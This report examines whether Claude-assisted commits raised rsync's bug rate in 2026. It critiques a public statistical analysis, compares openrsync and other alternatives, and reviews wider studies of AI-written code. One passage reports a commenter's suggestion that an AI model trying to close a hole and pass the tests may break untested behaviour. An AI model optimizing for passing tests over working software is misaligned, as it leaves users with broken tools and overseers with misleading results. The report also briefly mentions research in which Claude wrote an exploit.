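| Stapelberg's Go version | Small file servers and Go programs | Compression, `--safe-links`, extended attributes and incremental recursion |

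Staying on an old version is easiest, and it's reasonable for somebody like Ana if she only copies files between her own laptop and server over ssh. It is a bad choice for anyone who runs a public daemon. Stapelberg, who has no stake in the original program, tells people who rely on it to install 3.4.3 or later. Debian's patched version of 3.4.1 is safer than the unpatched one, but its patches include Claude-assisted commits. Somebody who wanted neither AI-written code nor known security holes would have to rewrite the fixes without AI.

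Openrsync is the most serious alternative. According to FreeBSD's package description, it accepts only a subset of rsync's options and officially supports only OpenBSD. The manual page for OpenBSD's *openrsync*, as of October 2025, lists `--compare-dest` but not `--link-dest` or `--copy-dest`, the other two options for incremental backups. With that version, Ana could still store only the files that had changed, but she couldn't use hard links to make each day's backup look complete. Apple's manual page, *OPENRSYNC(1)*, lists both missing options.

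Small differences can also cause problems. Panino used openrsync on OpenBSD to copy a file called `services` to `/tmp/services` on another computer. openrsync created a directory called `/tmp/services` and put the file inside it. A script that expected a file at that path would have failed.

Openrsync is not safer in every respect, either. Stapelberg found that it avoided nearly all of the vulnerabilities he examined, partly because it checks its input carefully and partly because it lacks the features that contained them. But he found that it was vulnerable to CVE-2026-29518, the symlink race that rsync fixed in 3.4.3. A user who switched in May to avoid Tridgell's faulty fix could have been exposed to the vulnerability he was fixing. On OpenBSD, openrsync can limit the damage by having the operating system block its access to files it doesn't need, but its developers warn that this protection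 is hard to reproduce on Linux.

Tar, which DeVault suggested, is a poor substitute for rsync for backups. If Ana used tar every night, it would send all 100 gigabytes each time, which is what issue #915 made rsync do.

Stapelberg wrote his version mainly to distribute software packages, and he deliberately kept it small. It doesn't support incremental recursion, which lets rsync start copying before it has listed every file, so a transfer of millions of files takes longer to begin. But leaving out features also avoided eight of the twelve security holes he studied, and his version is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that are easy to make in C. He thinks people should use a simple program unless they need the features of the full version of rsync.

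## The June 2026 analysis: method and results

People had been arguing about whether Claude made rsync buggier without counting the bugs. In early June, in a Lobsters discussion of Tridgell's blog post, a user called boramalper suggested charting the regressions after each release "to see if the number actually went up recently or not". Another user, bitshift, replied that such a chart wouldn't show everything but would at least be "something objective we could measure".

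Alexis Purslane, a GitHub user, took up the suggestion and posted the result on Hacker News on 5 June. *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?* compares versions 3.4.2 and 3.4.3 with 35 earlier releases. It counts bugs of every kind, whereas boramalper had wanted a chart of regressions. Counting all bugs is easier because nobody has to find out whether a broken feature used to work, but it includes faults that had been in rsync for years.

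### Who did the work

Purslane, who posts on Hacker News as logicprog, openly took a side in the dispute. In comments there, Purslane complained that AI's critics could rely on anecdotes while "the pro-AI crowd" had to produce careful studies. The first version of the page attributed the anger over 3.4.3 to "an enemy everyone had already decided to hate".

GLM 5.1, an AI model that competes with Claude, helped with the code and the mathematics and wrote the text of the first version. Purslane decided where to get the data, how to group it and what to measure. Purslane's wife, who has a master's degree in statistics from Penn State University, advised on which methods suited such a small dataset.

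Some readers suspected that GLM had made up figures. Purslane answered that a script calculates the numbers and inserts them into the page, and that anyone can download the scripts and repeat the whole process. The published table, which lists the bugs and commits for every release, supports this answer. Recalculating the rates, averages and main test results from those columns gives the same figures, though this doesn't check the bug counts themselves.

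Purslane also tried "six or seven different methodologies" before settling on one. Trying several can easily lead an analyst to choose the one that gives the answer they hoped for, but according to Purslane, they all supported the same conclusion.

### Matching bugs and commits to releases

The bug reports came from rsync's GitHub issues, its older Bugzilla bug tracker, and its mailing list. A script searched the mailing list for subject lines that resembled bug reports and compared them with the project's issue tracking.

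Purslane then assigned each bug to a release. Bugzilla reports have a version field, so Purslane used that. For reports from GitHub and the mailing list, Purslane used the newest release at the time of the report.

The analysis counts each bug against the release that was current when the bug was reported. For example, a bug reported on GitHub on 25 May 2026 counts against version 3.4.3, which was then five days old, even if the user was still running 3.4.1 or the mistake had been in the code since 2024. This rule doesn't require investigating individual bugs, so one person could apply it to more than twenty years of reports in a few days. But it sometimes counts a bug against a release that didn't introduce it.

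Commits were simpler to match to releases. Programmers mark each release with a tag, a label attached to one commit. Purslane sorted all the commits by date and assigned each release the ones between the previous release's tag and its own. Commits from trial versions counted toward the finished release.

Purslane treated a release as a Claude release if any of its commits named Claude. Version 3.4.2 therefore counts as one, although most of its commits don't mention Claude. Even the commits that do can be misleading. One in 3.4.2 filled new memory with zeros, a change that a critic had blamed on Claude. Tridgell said in a GitHub comment that the change "was my idea and my change". He had asked Claude to tidy up a series of commits, and Claude had added its name to this one. Users quoted his comment in the Hacker News thread, which was also titled *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*

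### The rate for each release

A release with 300 commits has more chances to break something than a release with 30, so Purslane divided the number of bugs by the number of commits:

```
bugs per 10 commits = (bugs ÷ commits) × 10
```

Version 3.4.2 had 4 bugs and 50 commits, or 0.80 bugs per ten commits. Version 3.4.3 had 23 bugs and 34 commits, or 6.76 per ten commits, which is more than eight times the rate for 3.4.2.

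The table lists these two releases and some earlier ones. The last column shows how many of the 35 earlier releases had a lower rate.

| Release | Bugs | Commits | Bugs per 10 commits | Earlier releases with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6.1 | 5 | 444 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3.0.0 | 64 | 909 | 0.70 | 9 |
| 2.6.8 | 12 | 72 | 1.67 | 17 |
| 3.1.0 | 170 | 571 | 2.98 | 22 |
| 3.3.0 | 76 | 38 | 20.00 | 32 |
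| 3.2.7 | 128 | 60 | 21.33 | 33 |
| 3.4.0 | 6 | 60 | 1.00 | 11 |
| 3.4.1 | 102 | 9 | 113.33 | 34 |
| **3.4.2** | 4 | 50 | 0.80 | 11 |
| **3.4.3** | 23 | 34 | 6.76 | 26 |

Version 3.4.1 has the highest rate, more than five times that of the next release. Purslane emphasized this because 3.4.1 had caused no outrage. But 3.4.1 was a hurried repair with only nine commits. It remained the newest release for fifteen months, so nearly everything people reported in that time counted against it, including faults from 3.4.0.

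Purslane admitted that the measure was "a blunt instrument". It counts a spelling correction the same as a security fix, and a wrong word in the manual the same as a failed backup. Purslane thought this was fair because the accusation that Claude was making rsync worse was just as blunt. That is a reasonable reply to the accusation, but it doesn't make the measure a better way to answer the question in the title.

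### Were the two releases unusual?

Purslane compared the Claude releases with the 35 earlier ones in several ways, first by rank. Version 3.4.2 had a higher rate than 11 of the earlier releases (31st percentile), and version 3.4.3 had a higher rate than 26 (74th percentile).

Purslane then compared the Claude releases with the middle half of the 35 earlier rates. Without the lowest and highest quarters, those rates run from 0.65 to 6.82. Both Claude releases fall inside that range, which Purslane presented as a sign that they were typical. One more bug would have put version 3.4.3 outside it, with a rate of 7.06.

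Even version 3.4.3 had a rate below the earlier releases' average of 7.59, but version 3.4.1 raises that average a great deal. The median release of the 35, version 2.6.8, had a rate of 1.67, and 3.4.3 had four times that rate.

#### The pair test

The two Claude releases have an average rate of 3.78. Purslane wanted to know how often two releases made without Claude would do as badly. There are 595 ways to choose two releases from 35, so a computer can try them all.

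Versions 3.0.0 and 3.4.0, for example, have rates of 0.70 and 1.00. Their average is 0.85, so they did better than the Claude pair. Versions 3.4.0 and 3.3.0 did worse, with an average of 10.50. Of the 595 pairs, 271 (46%) have an average of at least 3.78.

This percentage is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if Claude made no difference. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if the p-value is below 5%. A value of 46% means two old releases picked at random would give a result at least this bad almost half the time.

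Nine earlier releases have higher published rates than 3.4.3, high enough that any pair containing one of them exceeds 3.78. These pairs make up 270 of the 271. So the result reflects how often past rsync releases were very buggy, at least by this way of counting.

#### Fisher's exact test

In a later version, Purslane added Fisher's exact test, which compares the two groups only by how many releases had rates above the median, the middle value of the earlier releases. Of those 35 releases, 17 were above the median, as was one of the two Claude releases, so the proportions were almost identical.

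The p-value can be worked out by hand. Of the 37 releases, 18 are above the median and 19 are not. If two are drawn at random, the chance that neither is above the median is 19/37 × 18/36, or about 26%. The chance that at least one is above it is therefore about 74%, so it is not surprising that this happened with the Claude releases. This 74% is the p-value Purslane reported.

#### The runs test

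Both tests treat releases from the early 2000s and from 2025 as equally good comparisons. That would be misleading if rsync's bug rate had stayed high or low for long periods. Purslane had some reason to worry about this, since the 2.x releases average 2.04 bugs per 10 commits and the 3.x releases, including the two with Claude, average 11.46.

The runs test looks for such periods. It marks each earlier release as low (L) or high (H), depending on which side of the median it falls, and puts the marks in order of release. The first ten are:

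```
L L L L  H H  L L L  H
```

Each unbroken stretch of the same letter is a run, so there are four runs here. If rsync had been good for a decade and then bad for a decade, the 35 releases would form only a few long runs. If good and bad releases came in random order, they would form about 18.5 runs on average.

The actual number of runs is 14, and the longest covers the six releases from 3.0.2 to 3.1.3, all of them high. Having fewer runs than the expected 18.5 could mean that there were good and bad periods, but a random order would produce a number at least this far from 18.5 about 12% of the time (p = 0.123). Purslane concluded that there was no evidence of clustering.

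Purslane also ranked the Claude releases among the 21 releases in the 3.x series alone. 3.4.2 had the 4th-lowest rate and 3.4.3 had the 13th-lowest. This comparison is probably fairer than the one with all 35 earlier releases, and it makes 3.4.3 look more ordinary.

### What Purslane concluded at first

The first version ended with a list of claims that Purslane thought the data supported or contradicted. Purslane listed the claim that the Claude releases were "statistically indistinguishable from historical releases" as supported, and the claim that Claude had clearly made things worse as contradicted. Purslane said the second claim rested on one social media user noticing a regression and seeing Claude's name nearby.

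The average rate of the two Claude releases was half the historical average, so Purslane also considered whether Claude had made rsync better. Purslane wrote that with only two releases, this difference could easily be due to chance, and that the data therefore showed the direction of Claude's effect, which was "not harmful", but not its size.

Those two statements are inconsistent. If chance could have produced the whole difference between the averages, it could also have hidden a harmful effect. Similarly, getting one head and one tail from two coin tosses gives no reason to think the coin is biased, but two tosses are too few to show that it is fair.

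Purslane also rejected the advice to wait for more bug reports, arguing that 3.4.3, then sixteen days old, had been out long enough for a comparison.

### How the analysis changed

Many Hacker News readers did not read as far as the statistics. The page opened with "No model. No assumptions. Just placement." and readers complained that it was obviously AI-written. So many of them flagged it that only a moderator could restore it. Purslane rewrote the text by hand, leaving in some spelling mistakes as proof, and a moderator then restored the page.

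Purslane next changed the data. Several readers had objected that a failed backup shouldn't count the same as a trivial fault. Purslane had an AI model rate the severity of about 2,000 bug reports under strict written rules, and checked that its ratings were consistent. According to Purslane's comments in *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*, the ratings were at first used only to remove reports that weren't about bugs. A reader who looked at the page around then quoted a rate of 5.00 for version 3.4.3. With 34 commits, that means 17 bugs instead of 23.

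Purslane then weighted each bug by its rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a release has 20 commits and three bugs: one that stops backups, rated 0.9, one that breaks a rarely used option, rated 0.5, and a spelling mistake in the help text, rated 0.1. The old method gives 1.5 bugs per 10 commits. The new one adds the ratings to get 1.5, divides by the 20 commits and multiplies by 10, which gives 0.75.

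This was a better measure in principle, because it gave more weight to serious failures. It also made the results depend more on an AI model's judgement. Purslane's earlier defence, that a script had done all the arithmetic, doesn't apply to the ratings.

Purslane said the weighting "did not change the analysis in any material way". That is true of the pair test, which still gave 46%. But according to the blog Herm-an's Workshop (2026), the two Claude releases now fell outside the middle half of past releases, one below and one above. The first version had relied heavily on both being inside. The pair test result didn't change because one release was unusually good and the other, 3.4.3, was unusually bad, so their average was still ordinary. Herm-an's Workshop also praised the analysis, and AI Beat's *rsync claude bug audit* (2026) describes this version, with its three tests, as a welcome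 change from anecdotes.

Purslane added a comparison of how many lines each release changed. The Claude releases changed far more lines than earlier ones but did not have more bugs, and Purslane counted this in Claude's favour. One reader replied that more code with the same number of bugs is a loss unless rsync needed the extra code. Another answered that rsync did need it, because much of the new code was fixes and tests.

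The most important criticism was of the conclusion. Purslane had written that Fisher's test gave "a decisive no" to the question of whether the Claude releases were significantly buggier. A commenter called runarberg objected that a high p-value meant only that there wasn't enough data to tell, and that Purslane was treating a lack of evidence for harm as evidence of no harm. Purslane edited the sentence, clarified others, and told runarberg that there was "no evidence at all of harm currently", a more modest claim than the first version's "not harmful".

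That claim is much easier to defend. Elsewhere in the comments, Purslane said the aim had only been to show that the outrage had no evidence behind it, and accepted that later releases might prove the critics right: "maybe I'll have to eat my words 5 releases down the line". The day after the page appeared, one commenter who had missed the difference was still telling others that it had answered the question in its title with "no".

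## What the analysis can and cannot show

Purslane ended up claiming only that there was no evidence of harm so far. That is reassuring only if the tests would probably have detected any harm that existed. A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. In the Hacker News thread *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*, a commenter called xmddmx guessed that a power calculation would show Purslane's tests to be "grossly under-powered".

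The published figures are enough to check this. The calculations in this section are this report's own and use the bug and commit counts from the first version of *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*.

### Could the tests have found harm?

The pair test compared the average bug rate of the two Claude releases with the averages of all 595 pairs of earlier releases. For a p-value below 5%, at most 29 of those pairs could have an average at least as high as the Claude pair's. But 34 pairs include version 3.4.1, which had 113.33 bugs per 10 commits, and all 34 average at least 56.72. The test therefore could not give a p-value below 5% unless the Claude releases averaged more than 56.72 bugs per 10 commits.

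The Claude pair therefore needed an average of about 57 to count as unusually bad. Version 3.4.2 had a rate of only 0.80, so 3.4.3 had to make up the rest:

```
(0.80 + 113.24) ÷ 2 = 57.02
113.24 × 34 commits ÷ 10 = 385 bugs
```

Version 3.4.3 had 23 bugs. To fail the test, it would have needed 385 in its first sixteen days, or 24 a day.

The same table can show how often the test would have detected a harmful effect. Suppose that, without Claude, the two releases would have had the bug rates of two earlier releases picked at random, and that Claude tripled both rates. The chance of detection is then the share of the 595 earlier pairs that pass the mark once their rates are tripled. The last column gives the result with 3.4.1 left out.

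| Claude's effect on the bug rate | Chance of a significant result | Without 3.4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Doubled it | 6% | 31% |
| Tripled it | 6% | 42% |
| Multiplied it by ten | 38% | 75% |

The pair test would have found no significant difference about 94% of the time if Claude had tripled rsync's bug rate, and about 95% of the time if Claude had not changed it. Suppose Ana thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. If she learns only that the test found no significant difference, she should lower her estimate that Claude tripled the rate from 50% to 49.7%.

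Fisher's exact test could not have found harm, so Purslane's "decisive no", since edited, was the only possible result. The test used only whether each release was above the median, so the worst possible case was for both Claude releases to be above it. In that case, 19 of the 37 releases would have been above the median, and two picked at random would both be above it 26% of the time (19/37 × 18/36). The p-value therefore could not have fallen below 26%, however many bugs the Claude releases had.

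Purslane replied to complaints about the tiny sample that people who blamed Claude had only the same two releases to go on. A commenter, davrosthedalek, pointed out that a weak study can truthfully report that it found no evidence. Both are right, but a study this weak would probably have found no evidence either way. Another commenter, wzdd, was happy with the conclusion "Dunno, can't tell yet", which is about as much as these tests support.

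### How much depends on version 3.4.1

Leaving out version 3.4.1 lowers the average of the earlier releases from 7.59 to 4.48. Version 3.4.3, with a rate of 6.76, is then worse than average instead of better.

One of the first version's main findings was that both Claude releases were in the middle half of past releases. This shouldn't carry much weight, because it depends on whether 3.4.1 is included and how the range is calculated. Version 3.4.3 was one bug away from crossing the range's upper edge, 6.82, which is halfway between two releases with rates of 4.00 and 9.65. No earlier release has a rate in between. If 3.4.1 is left out and the edge is calculated in the same way, it falls to 3.98, and 3.4.3 is well outside. Some statisticians would instead put the edge at 9.65 for the full list, which would leave 3.4.3 comfortably inside.

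The pair test gives nearly the same result with or without 3.4.1. When that version is excluded, 237 of the remaining 561 pairs (42%) do at least as badly as the Claude pair, compared with 46% when it is included. Excluding it makes the test better at detecting harm, but still not very good. Version 3.4.3 would have needed 79 bugs for a significant result, more than three times as many as it had.

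Purslane took the average of the releases' rates, so a release with nine commits counts as much as one with 900. It is just as reasonable to add up all the bugs and divide by all the commits:

| Comparison | Earlier releases | Claude releases |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the releases' rates | 7.59 | 3.78 |
| The same, without 3.4.1 | 4.48 | 3.78 |
| All bugs divided by all commits, times ten | 2.05 | 3.21 |
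| The same, from version 3.0.0 onwards | 3.71 | 3.21 |

The Claude releases have half the old bug rate in the first row and more than 1.5 times the old rate in the third. None of these choices is obviously wrong, so we can learn very little about Claude from the direction of the difference.

A commenter called aesthesia objected that many bugs counted against 3.4.1 probably came from 3.4.0, which was current for only one day. This is true of some, including issues #724 and #725, in which resumed transfers never finished because of a mistake in 3.4.0. Treating the two versions as one release gives 108 bugs in 69 commits, or 15.65 per ten commits. That is much lower than the rate for 3.4.1 alone but still more than twice the rate for 3.4.3, so the correction doesn't help the critics much.

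aesthesia also wondered whether 3.4.1 might contain AI-written code that nobody had labelled. Purslane replied that there was no evidence for this, and that taking a high bug count as a sign of AI assumes what the critics were trying to prove. After looking at the project's history, aesthesia agreed that it was unlikely, because there were few commits of any kind until large batches of Claude-assisted ones appeared in 2026.

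Purslane had pointed to the lack of outrage over rsync 3.4.1. A user called sfink objected that one terrible release made without Claude proves nothing unless somebody believes that only AI can make software worse. Replying as logicprog, Purslane said the example was meant to show the "hypocrisy of the anti-AI crowd", not to be statistical proof. It works for that purpose, but 3.4.1 was also in the data, where it raised the historical average by three points and made the pair test almost useless.

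### How long people had to find bugs

People usually go on finding bugs in a release for months after it comes out. Version 3.4.3 had been out for sixteen days when Purslane's page appeared. The table shows how long each release was current, using the dates on the rsync website, with 5 June as the end date for 3.4.3.

| Release | Days as current version | Bugs | Bugs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2.2 | 33 | 20 | 0.61 |
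| 3.2.7 | 534 | 128 | 0.24 |
| 3.3.0 | 283 | 76 | 0.27 |
| 3.4.0 | 1 | 6 | 6.00 |
| 3.4.1 | 468 | 102 | 0.22 |
| **3.4.2** | 22 | 4 | 0.18 |
| **3.4.3** | 16 | 23 | 1.44 |

By this measure, 3.4.3 looks terrible. It collected bugs more than six times as fast as 3.4.1, the worst release in Purslane's table.

Bugs per day is also misleading, mostly in the opposite direction. People tend to report many bugs soon after a release, when many people install it and obvious bugs appear immediately. Reports then slow down. A release that lasts sixteen days has only the busy period, while a long quiet period lowers the average for one that lasts fifteen months. The distortion is especially clear for version 3.4.0, which had six bugs in its only day and so has a rate four times that of 3.4.3.

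Publicity must also have increased the count for 3.4.3. From 30 May, hundreds of people were arguing about whether rsync was broken, and some of them went looking for faults. Someone whose backup failed that week was much more likely to suspect rsync and report the failure than someone whose backup failed in a quiet month. The table cannot show how many of the 23 reports would have been filed without the publicity.

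The dates of the old reports don't always fit these periods, either. Bugzilla reports count against the version named in them, so a report of a fault in 3.2.2 made a year later still added to that version's count.

Even so, exposure time is a serious problem for Purslane's comparison. Release 3.4.3 looks fairly ordinary mainly because nine earlier releases had a higher bug rate. Seven of them (3.1.1, 3.1.2, 3.1.3, 3.2.3, 3.2.7, 3.3.0 and 3.4.1) were each the current version for more than nine months, at least seventeen times as long as 3.4.3 had been, so bugs had far longer to turn up. The other two, 2.6.2 and 3.0.2, had only 17 and 9 commits, so even a few bugs would give them a high rate per commit.

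Purslane at first rejected the advice to wait for more reports. When aesthesia raised the problem of time, Purslane called the point fair and offered to publish figures on how long people usually take to find bugs.

But waiting wouldn't have helped much under Purslane's rule, because once version 3.4.4 came out on 8 June, any new GitHub report about a fault in 3.4.3 would count against 3.4.4. If Tridgell published a new version every week, each would be assigned only a few bugs under this rule, however bad the code was.

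### Which bugs count, and how much?

Purslane defended the simple count as a reply to an equally blunt accusation. A commenter called geraneum asked whether a bad criticism "somehow makes it ok to use a bad metric". Purslane answered that the critics were talking about the number of bugs and Claude's commits, so those were the right things to count. Others added that the people accusing Claude should have to prove their claim, and that these accusers hadn't counted anything.

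That is a good defence against critics who say only that rsync has more bugs now, but many had a more specific complaint. As atmavatar pointed out, the dispute began with a report that incremental backups had stopped working, and those are the only reason many people use rsync. To Ana, one working backup matters more than ten spelling mistakes in the manual.

skeledrew replied that a fair study of severity would have to cover all the earlier bug reports as well, and expected it to find a similar mix of serious and trivial faults throughout rsync's history. That was a reasonable guess. Purslane did later weight the bugs by severity, but an average of that kind can still hide a few disasters among many small faults. Another reader, AEVL, suggested counting only bugs with a severity of at least 90 out of 100. Purslane invited AEVL to try it but doubted that it would tell anyone much. With so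 few such bugs in any one release, that was probably right.

A commenter called cobertos noticed another odd result in the revised version. Release 3.4.2 now had a perfect score of zero, and cobertos thought it was misleading to average that with the score of 3.4.3. Purslane explained that 3.4.2 had four bugs before feature requests and questions were removed, and argued that dropping one of only two Claude releases because it looked odd would be more arbitrary than keeping it.

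Purslane was right to keep version 3.4.2 in the analysis, but its count of zero bugs is wrong. That version introduced the memory change that the project later withdrew. Somebody reported the problem as issue #959 after 3.4.3 came out, so the rule counts it against 3.4.3. This doesn't change the total for the two Claude releases, but it makes 3.4.2 appear to have no bugs when users had noticed one.

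Some of the 23 reports were also duplicates. Four people reported that 3.4.3 would not build on certain Linux systems, and two reported that it could no longer find earlier backups. If all six were counted, the 23 reports cover at most 19 different faults, which would lower the rate from 6.76 to 5.59. The counts for older releases must contain duplicates too, though a release that thousands of people are arguing about probably attracts more. But several reports of one fault can also mean that it affects many people, so removing duplicates loses some useful information.

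### Is a commit a sensible unit?

One programmer may record a day's work as a single commit and another may record the same work as ten. If Tridgell had divided the work in 3.4.3 into 68 commits instead of 34, the release's bug rate would have halved without any change to the program. bsza called a commit "a measure of nothing" and said that anyone could get the rate close to zero while ruining the software.

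Purslane replied that the number of commits had, if anything, made Claude look worse, because the Claude releases had fewer commits than earlier ones. bsza accused Purslane of making this up. The table supports Purslane, since 3.4.2 and 3.4.3 had 50 and 34 commits and the median for the earlier releases is 72. The claim is less true when the comparison is limited to recent releases, since the five before 3.4.2 had between 9 and 60 commits.

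Purslane also said that dividing bugs by changed lines would have made Claude look better, which is probably true. But that measure would favor long-winded code. A programmer who fixes a problem in 500 lines and causes five bugs would score better than one who fixes it in 50 lines and causes one.

A deeper objection to measuring bugs per commit is that users are affected by the total number of bugs, not the rate. Suppose that rsync used to get 20 commits a year, 2 of which caused bugs, and that with Claude's help it gets 200, 20 of which cause bugs. The rate is the same, but users face ten times as many bugs. One reader of a copy of the thread, *Did Claude Increase Bugs in rsync?*, made this point about backups, arguing that people who want stability are much worse off if the error rate stays steady while the number of significant changes in a release rises from 5 to 200.

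Bugs per commit is a rough measure of whether Claude writes worse code than Tridgell. Most users have more reason to care whether rsync became less reliable after Tridgell started using Claude. Serious faults per year, or the share of upgrades that break something, would be a better measure of that.

### Did more changes simply mean more bugs?

Many of Tridgell's defenders agreed with jbert that AI-found security holes had led to more changes, and so to more bugs. The Go developer rsc expected this to happen to any maintainer flooded with reports. Purslane went further in the first version of the analysis and concluded, "This is not a Claude problem."

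The first step of this argument is well supported. Ryan A. and Duong (2026) report in *Feeding Claude Phrack Articles for Fun and Profit* that a colleague gave Claude an article about attacking rsync from the hacker magazine Phrack, and Claude wrote a program that used the holes described there to break into a computer. From a single prompt, it then adapted the program to a different type of processor in ninety minutes. When the team asked it to examine the repaired version of rsync, it found new bugs. They published this on 9 April, six weeks before rsync 3.4.3 came out.

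There is also good evidence that security fixes cause new bugs, whoever writes them. Version 3.4.0 of rsync needed a repair the next day. According to rsc's list of Go releases, the Go team fixed ten security issues on 7 October 2025, then published another release six days later because one of the fixes had caused a problem. People usually write security fixes in a hurry and can't test them publicly for long without revealing the vulnerability to attackers.

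The number of changes can't explain the difference between the two Claude releases. Version 3.4.3 had fewer commits than 3.4.2 and almost six times as many bugs. Purslane's measure divides by the number of commits, so if each commit carried the same risk, the rate should have stayed about the same, but it rose more than eightfold. The kind of change is a better explanation, because 3.4.2 consisted largely of bug fixes, while 3.4.3 changed how rsync opens files throughout the program. The publicity around 3.4.3 probably explains some of the difference too.

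The argument also doesn't rule out Claude as a cause of the regressions. AI created some of the extra work by finding holes, but it also let one retired volunteer do so much of that work in a few weeks. Without Claude, Tridgell might have fixed the same holes more slowly, made smaller changes, or asked for help sooner. Any of these could have led to fewer regressions, or left users exposed to attack for longer. A commenter called lokar said that changing a program ten times as fast would cause more bugs even if clones of its existing maintainers did the work. That is very likely true, but Tridgell had no such extra maintainers to do the work instead of Claude.

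sfink saw that this was a problem for both sides. The two releases that Claude helped with were also responses to an unusual flood of security reports, so the data can't separate the effect of Claude from the effect of the emergency. To do that, one would need either emergency releases made without Claude or ordinary releases made with it.

sfink also suggested that AI might cause a different type of bug, one that bothers users more. An AI model that is trying to close a hole and pass the tests may break something useful that no test covers. Purslane replied that Tridgell had said he deliberately put security ahead of compatibility, so this was his decision and not Claude's. Both can be true. Tridgell chose to be strict, but he presumably didn't choose to stop people using `../01` for their earlier backups. That failure fits sfink's description very well, although Tridgell's own code from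 2024 had failed in similar ways.

### What a better test would involve

Somebody with a few weeks to spare could answer the question much better using public records. They would need to change four things.

An analysis could count the faults reported in the first 16 days, or the first 60, after every release. This would remove the advantage that short-lived releases have in Purslane's table. nazgul17 suggested survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive when a study ends. Here it would measure how long each release or commit lasts before somebody finds a fault in it. A commit with no known faults after 16 days would count as having lasted at least 16 days, not as free of bugs.

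Programmers could trace each fault to the commit that caused it, instead of blaming whichever release was current, by bisecting. This means testing the version halfway between one that works and one that doesn't, then repeating the process with the half that contains the fault. Seven tests are enough to search the 84 commits between 3.4.1 and 3.4.3. Fieldhaven or anyone else who could reproduce the failed backup could have done this in an afternoon. Reading the code, as amluto and cyphar did, can then show what went wrong.

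Researchers could combine reports of the same fault and have people rate how serious each fault was without knowing which release it came from or whether Claude was involved.

An analysis could compare Claude-assisted security fixes with security fixes that programmers wrote without AI, such as those in rsync 3.4.0. Comparing the Claude-assisted fixes with corrections to the manual would be unfair to Claude.

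Even when faults are traced to commits, the answer can depend on small decisions. Four faults in 3.4.2 and 3.4.3 trace to four separate commits that name Claude: the memory change, the lost earlier backups, the servers that could not send any files, and the failure to build on some Linux systems. Of the 84 commits in the two releases, 37 name Claude. If four commits were picked at random from the 84, all four would name Claude only about 3% of the time, which looks like significant evidence against Claude.

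But by Tridgell's account, he wrote the memory change himself. If that commit is moved to the group without Claude's name, the chance that at least three of the four would have Claude's name on them is about 21%. If the memory change stays where it is but just one of the faults of unknown origin came from a commit without Claude's name, the chance rises to about 11%. Most of the risky security work was in the Claude-assisted commits, so even a 3% chance wouldn't prove that Claude made that work more dangerous.

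rsync may be too small to settle the matter alone. A study of hundreds of projects would have a much better chance of separating the effect of AI from one maintainer's bad month.

### What larger studies have found

Researchers had begun to publish such studies before the rsync dispute. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied about 800 GitHub projects that had started using Cursor, an AI programming tool. They compared each project before and after it adopted Cursor, and with similar projects that hadn't. Projects using Cursor produced code much faster at first, but this advantage soon faded. Warnings from static analysis tools, which check code for likely mistakes without running it, rose by about 30% and stayed high. The code also became more complex, and the researchers found that these problems later slowed the projects down.

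This is a far stronger design than a comparison of two rsync releases with 35 older ones, because it has a control group and can allow for changes that affected all projects at the time. But warnings and complexity aren't the same as regressions. A program can trigger many warnings and still make perfect backups, and Tridgell could not have learned from any warning that people store their backups next to each other.

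*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, also from 2025, by Domenico Cotroneo, Cristina Improta and Pietro Liguori, compared more than 500,000 pieces of Python and Java code, some written by people and some by three AI models. The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. The human code was more complex and had more problems that would make it hard to maintain. The study is less relevant to rsync because the models worked on isolated pieces of code, without an experienced maintainer to direct them and correct the result.

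CodeRabbit, a company that sells automatic code review, studied something closer to Tridgell's way of working. In December 2025 it published a comparison of 470 pull requests to open-source projects, 320 of which showed signs that AI had helped to write them. Those 320 averaged 10.83 problems each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 for the rest. But CodeRabbit profits if people worry about AI-written code, and it used its own product to find the problems. It also couldn't be sure that the other 150 pull requests were free of AI. For these reasons, its figure is weaker evidence than the academic work.

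All three studies give some reason to expect more faults when AI helps to write code, though none measured regressions in an old C program with an expert maintainer. They also tested tools from 2025 or earlier, which were older than the Claude models that Tridgell credited. The effect in rsync could easily be larger or smaller, or there might be none.

If Claude increased rsync's bug rate by as much as CodeRabbit's figure suggests, Purslane's pair test would have had about a 6% chance of detecting it. Without version 3.4.1 in the data, the chance would have been about 25%.

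## What the project did next: releases 3.4.4 and 3.5.0

Tridgell released 3.4.4 on 8 June, three days after Purslane's analysis appeared. In the announcement, he apologised for the regressions in 3.4.3 and warned that version 3.5.0 would soon follow with "a lot more security updates". Version 3.5.0 closed 33 security holes, compared with six in 3.4.3. The project was about to repeat the same risky kind of work on a larger scale, so it had to find a safer way to do it.

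### What the project blamed

The rsync website attributes the faults in 3.4.3 to narrow tests and to the secrecy of security releases, which rules out a wide public trial. Both reasons are good, but they explain only why nobody caught the mistakes before the release, not why Tridgell made them. The website doesn't mention AI or the speed of the work. It also doesn't mention code review by a second expert, which might have helped as much as better tests. After the release, amluto and cyphar found several faults just by reading the code. Secrecy makes such review harder, but a maintainer can still show unpublished fixes to a few people he trusts.

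Tridgell then arranged something similar by creating a private mailing list, rsync-security, for people willing to test 3.5.0 before its release. He began by adding people who had worked on earlier rsync security problems. The easiest way for anyone else to join was to be recommended by someone he trusted or by a member of the list where Linux distributors discuss undisclosed vulnerabilities.

He also supplied patches for distributors that were staying on 3.2.7 or 3.4.1. Each version had one set for the original release and another for packages that already had the May fixes.

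### Fedora and AlmaLinux after the regressions

Fedora, a version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, lets volunteers test updates before everyone receives them. Michal Ruprich, who maintains its rsync package, had already withdrawn 3.4.3. According to Fedora's *rsync-3.4.4-1.fc44* (2026), Ruprich then offered 3.4.3 again by mistake, under the heading 3.4.4, after clicking the wrong build. A tester noticed the version number.

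Once the right version was there, a tester called lecris asked whether everything was really working. Fedora's automatic tests had missed the failures in 3.4.3, and lecris said regression reports still seemed to be "pouring in", linking to one, issue #1002. The other testers who commented on 3.4.4 had no trouble with it, so the remark is evidence that people were still reporting faults, but not that 3.4.4 was as bad as 3.4.3. Ruprich answered that nobody could test every possible use, and that 3.4.4 had passed the much larger set of tests for Red Hat's commercial version of Linux.

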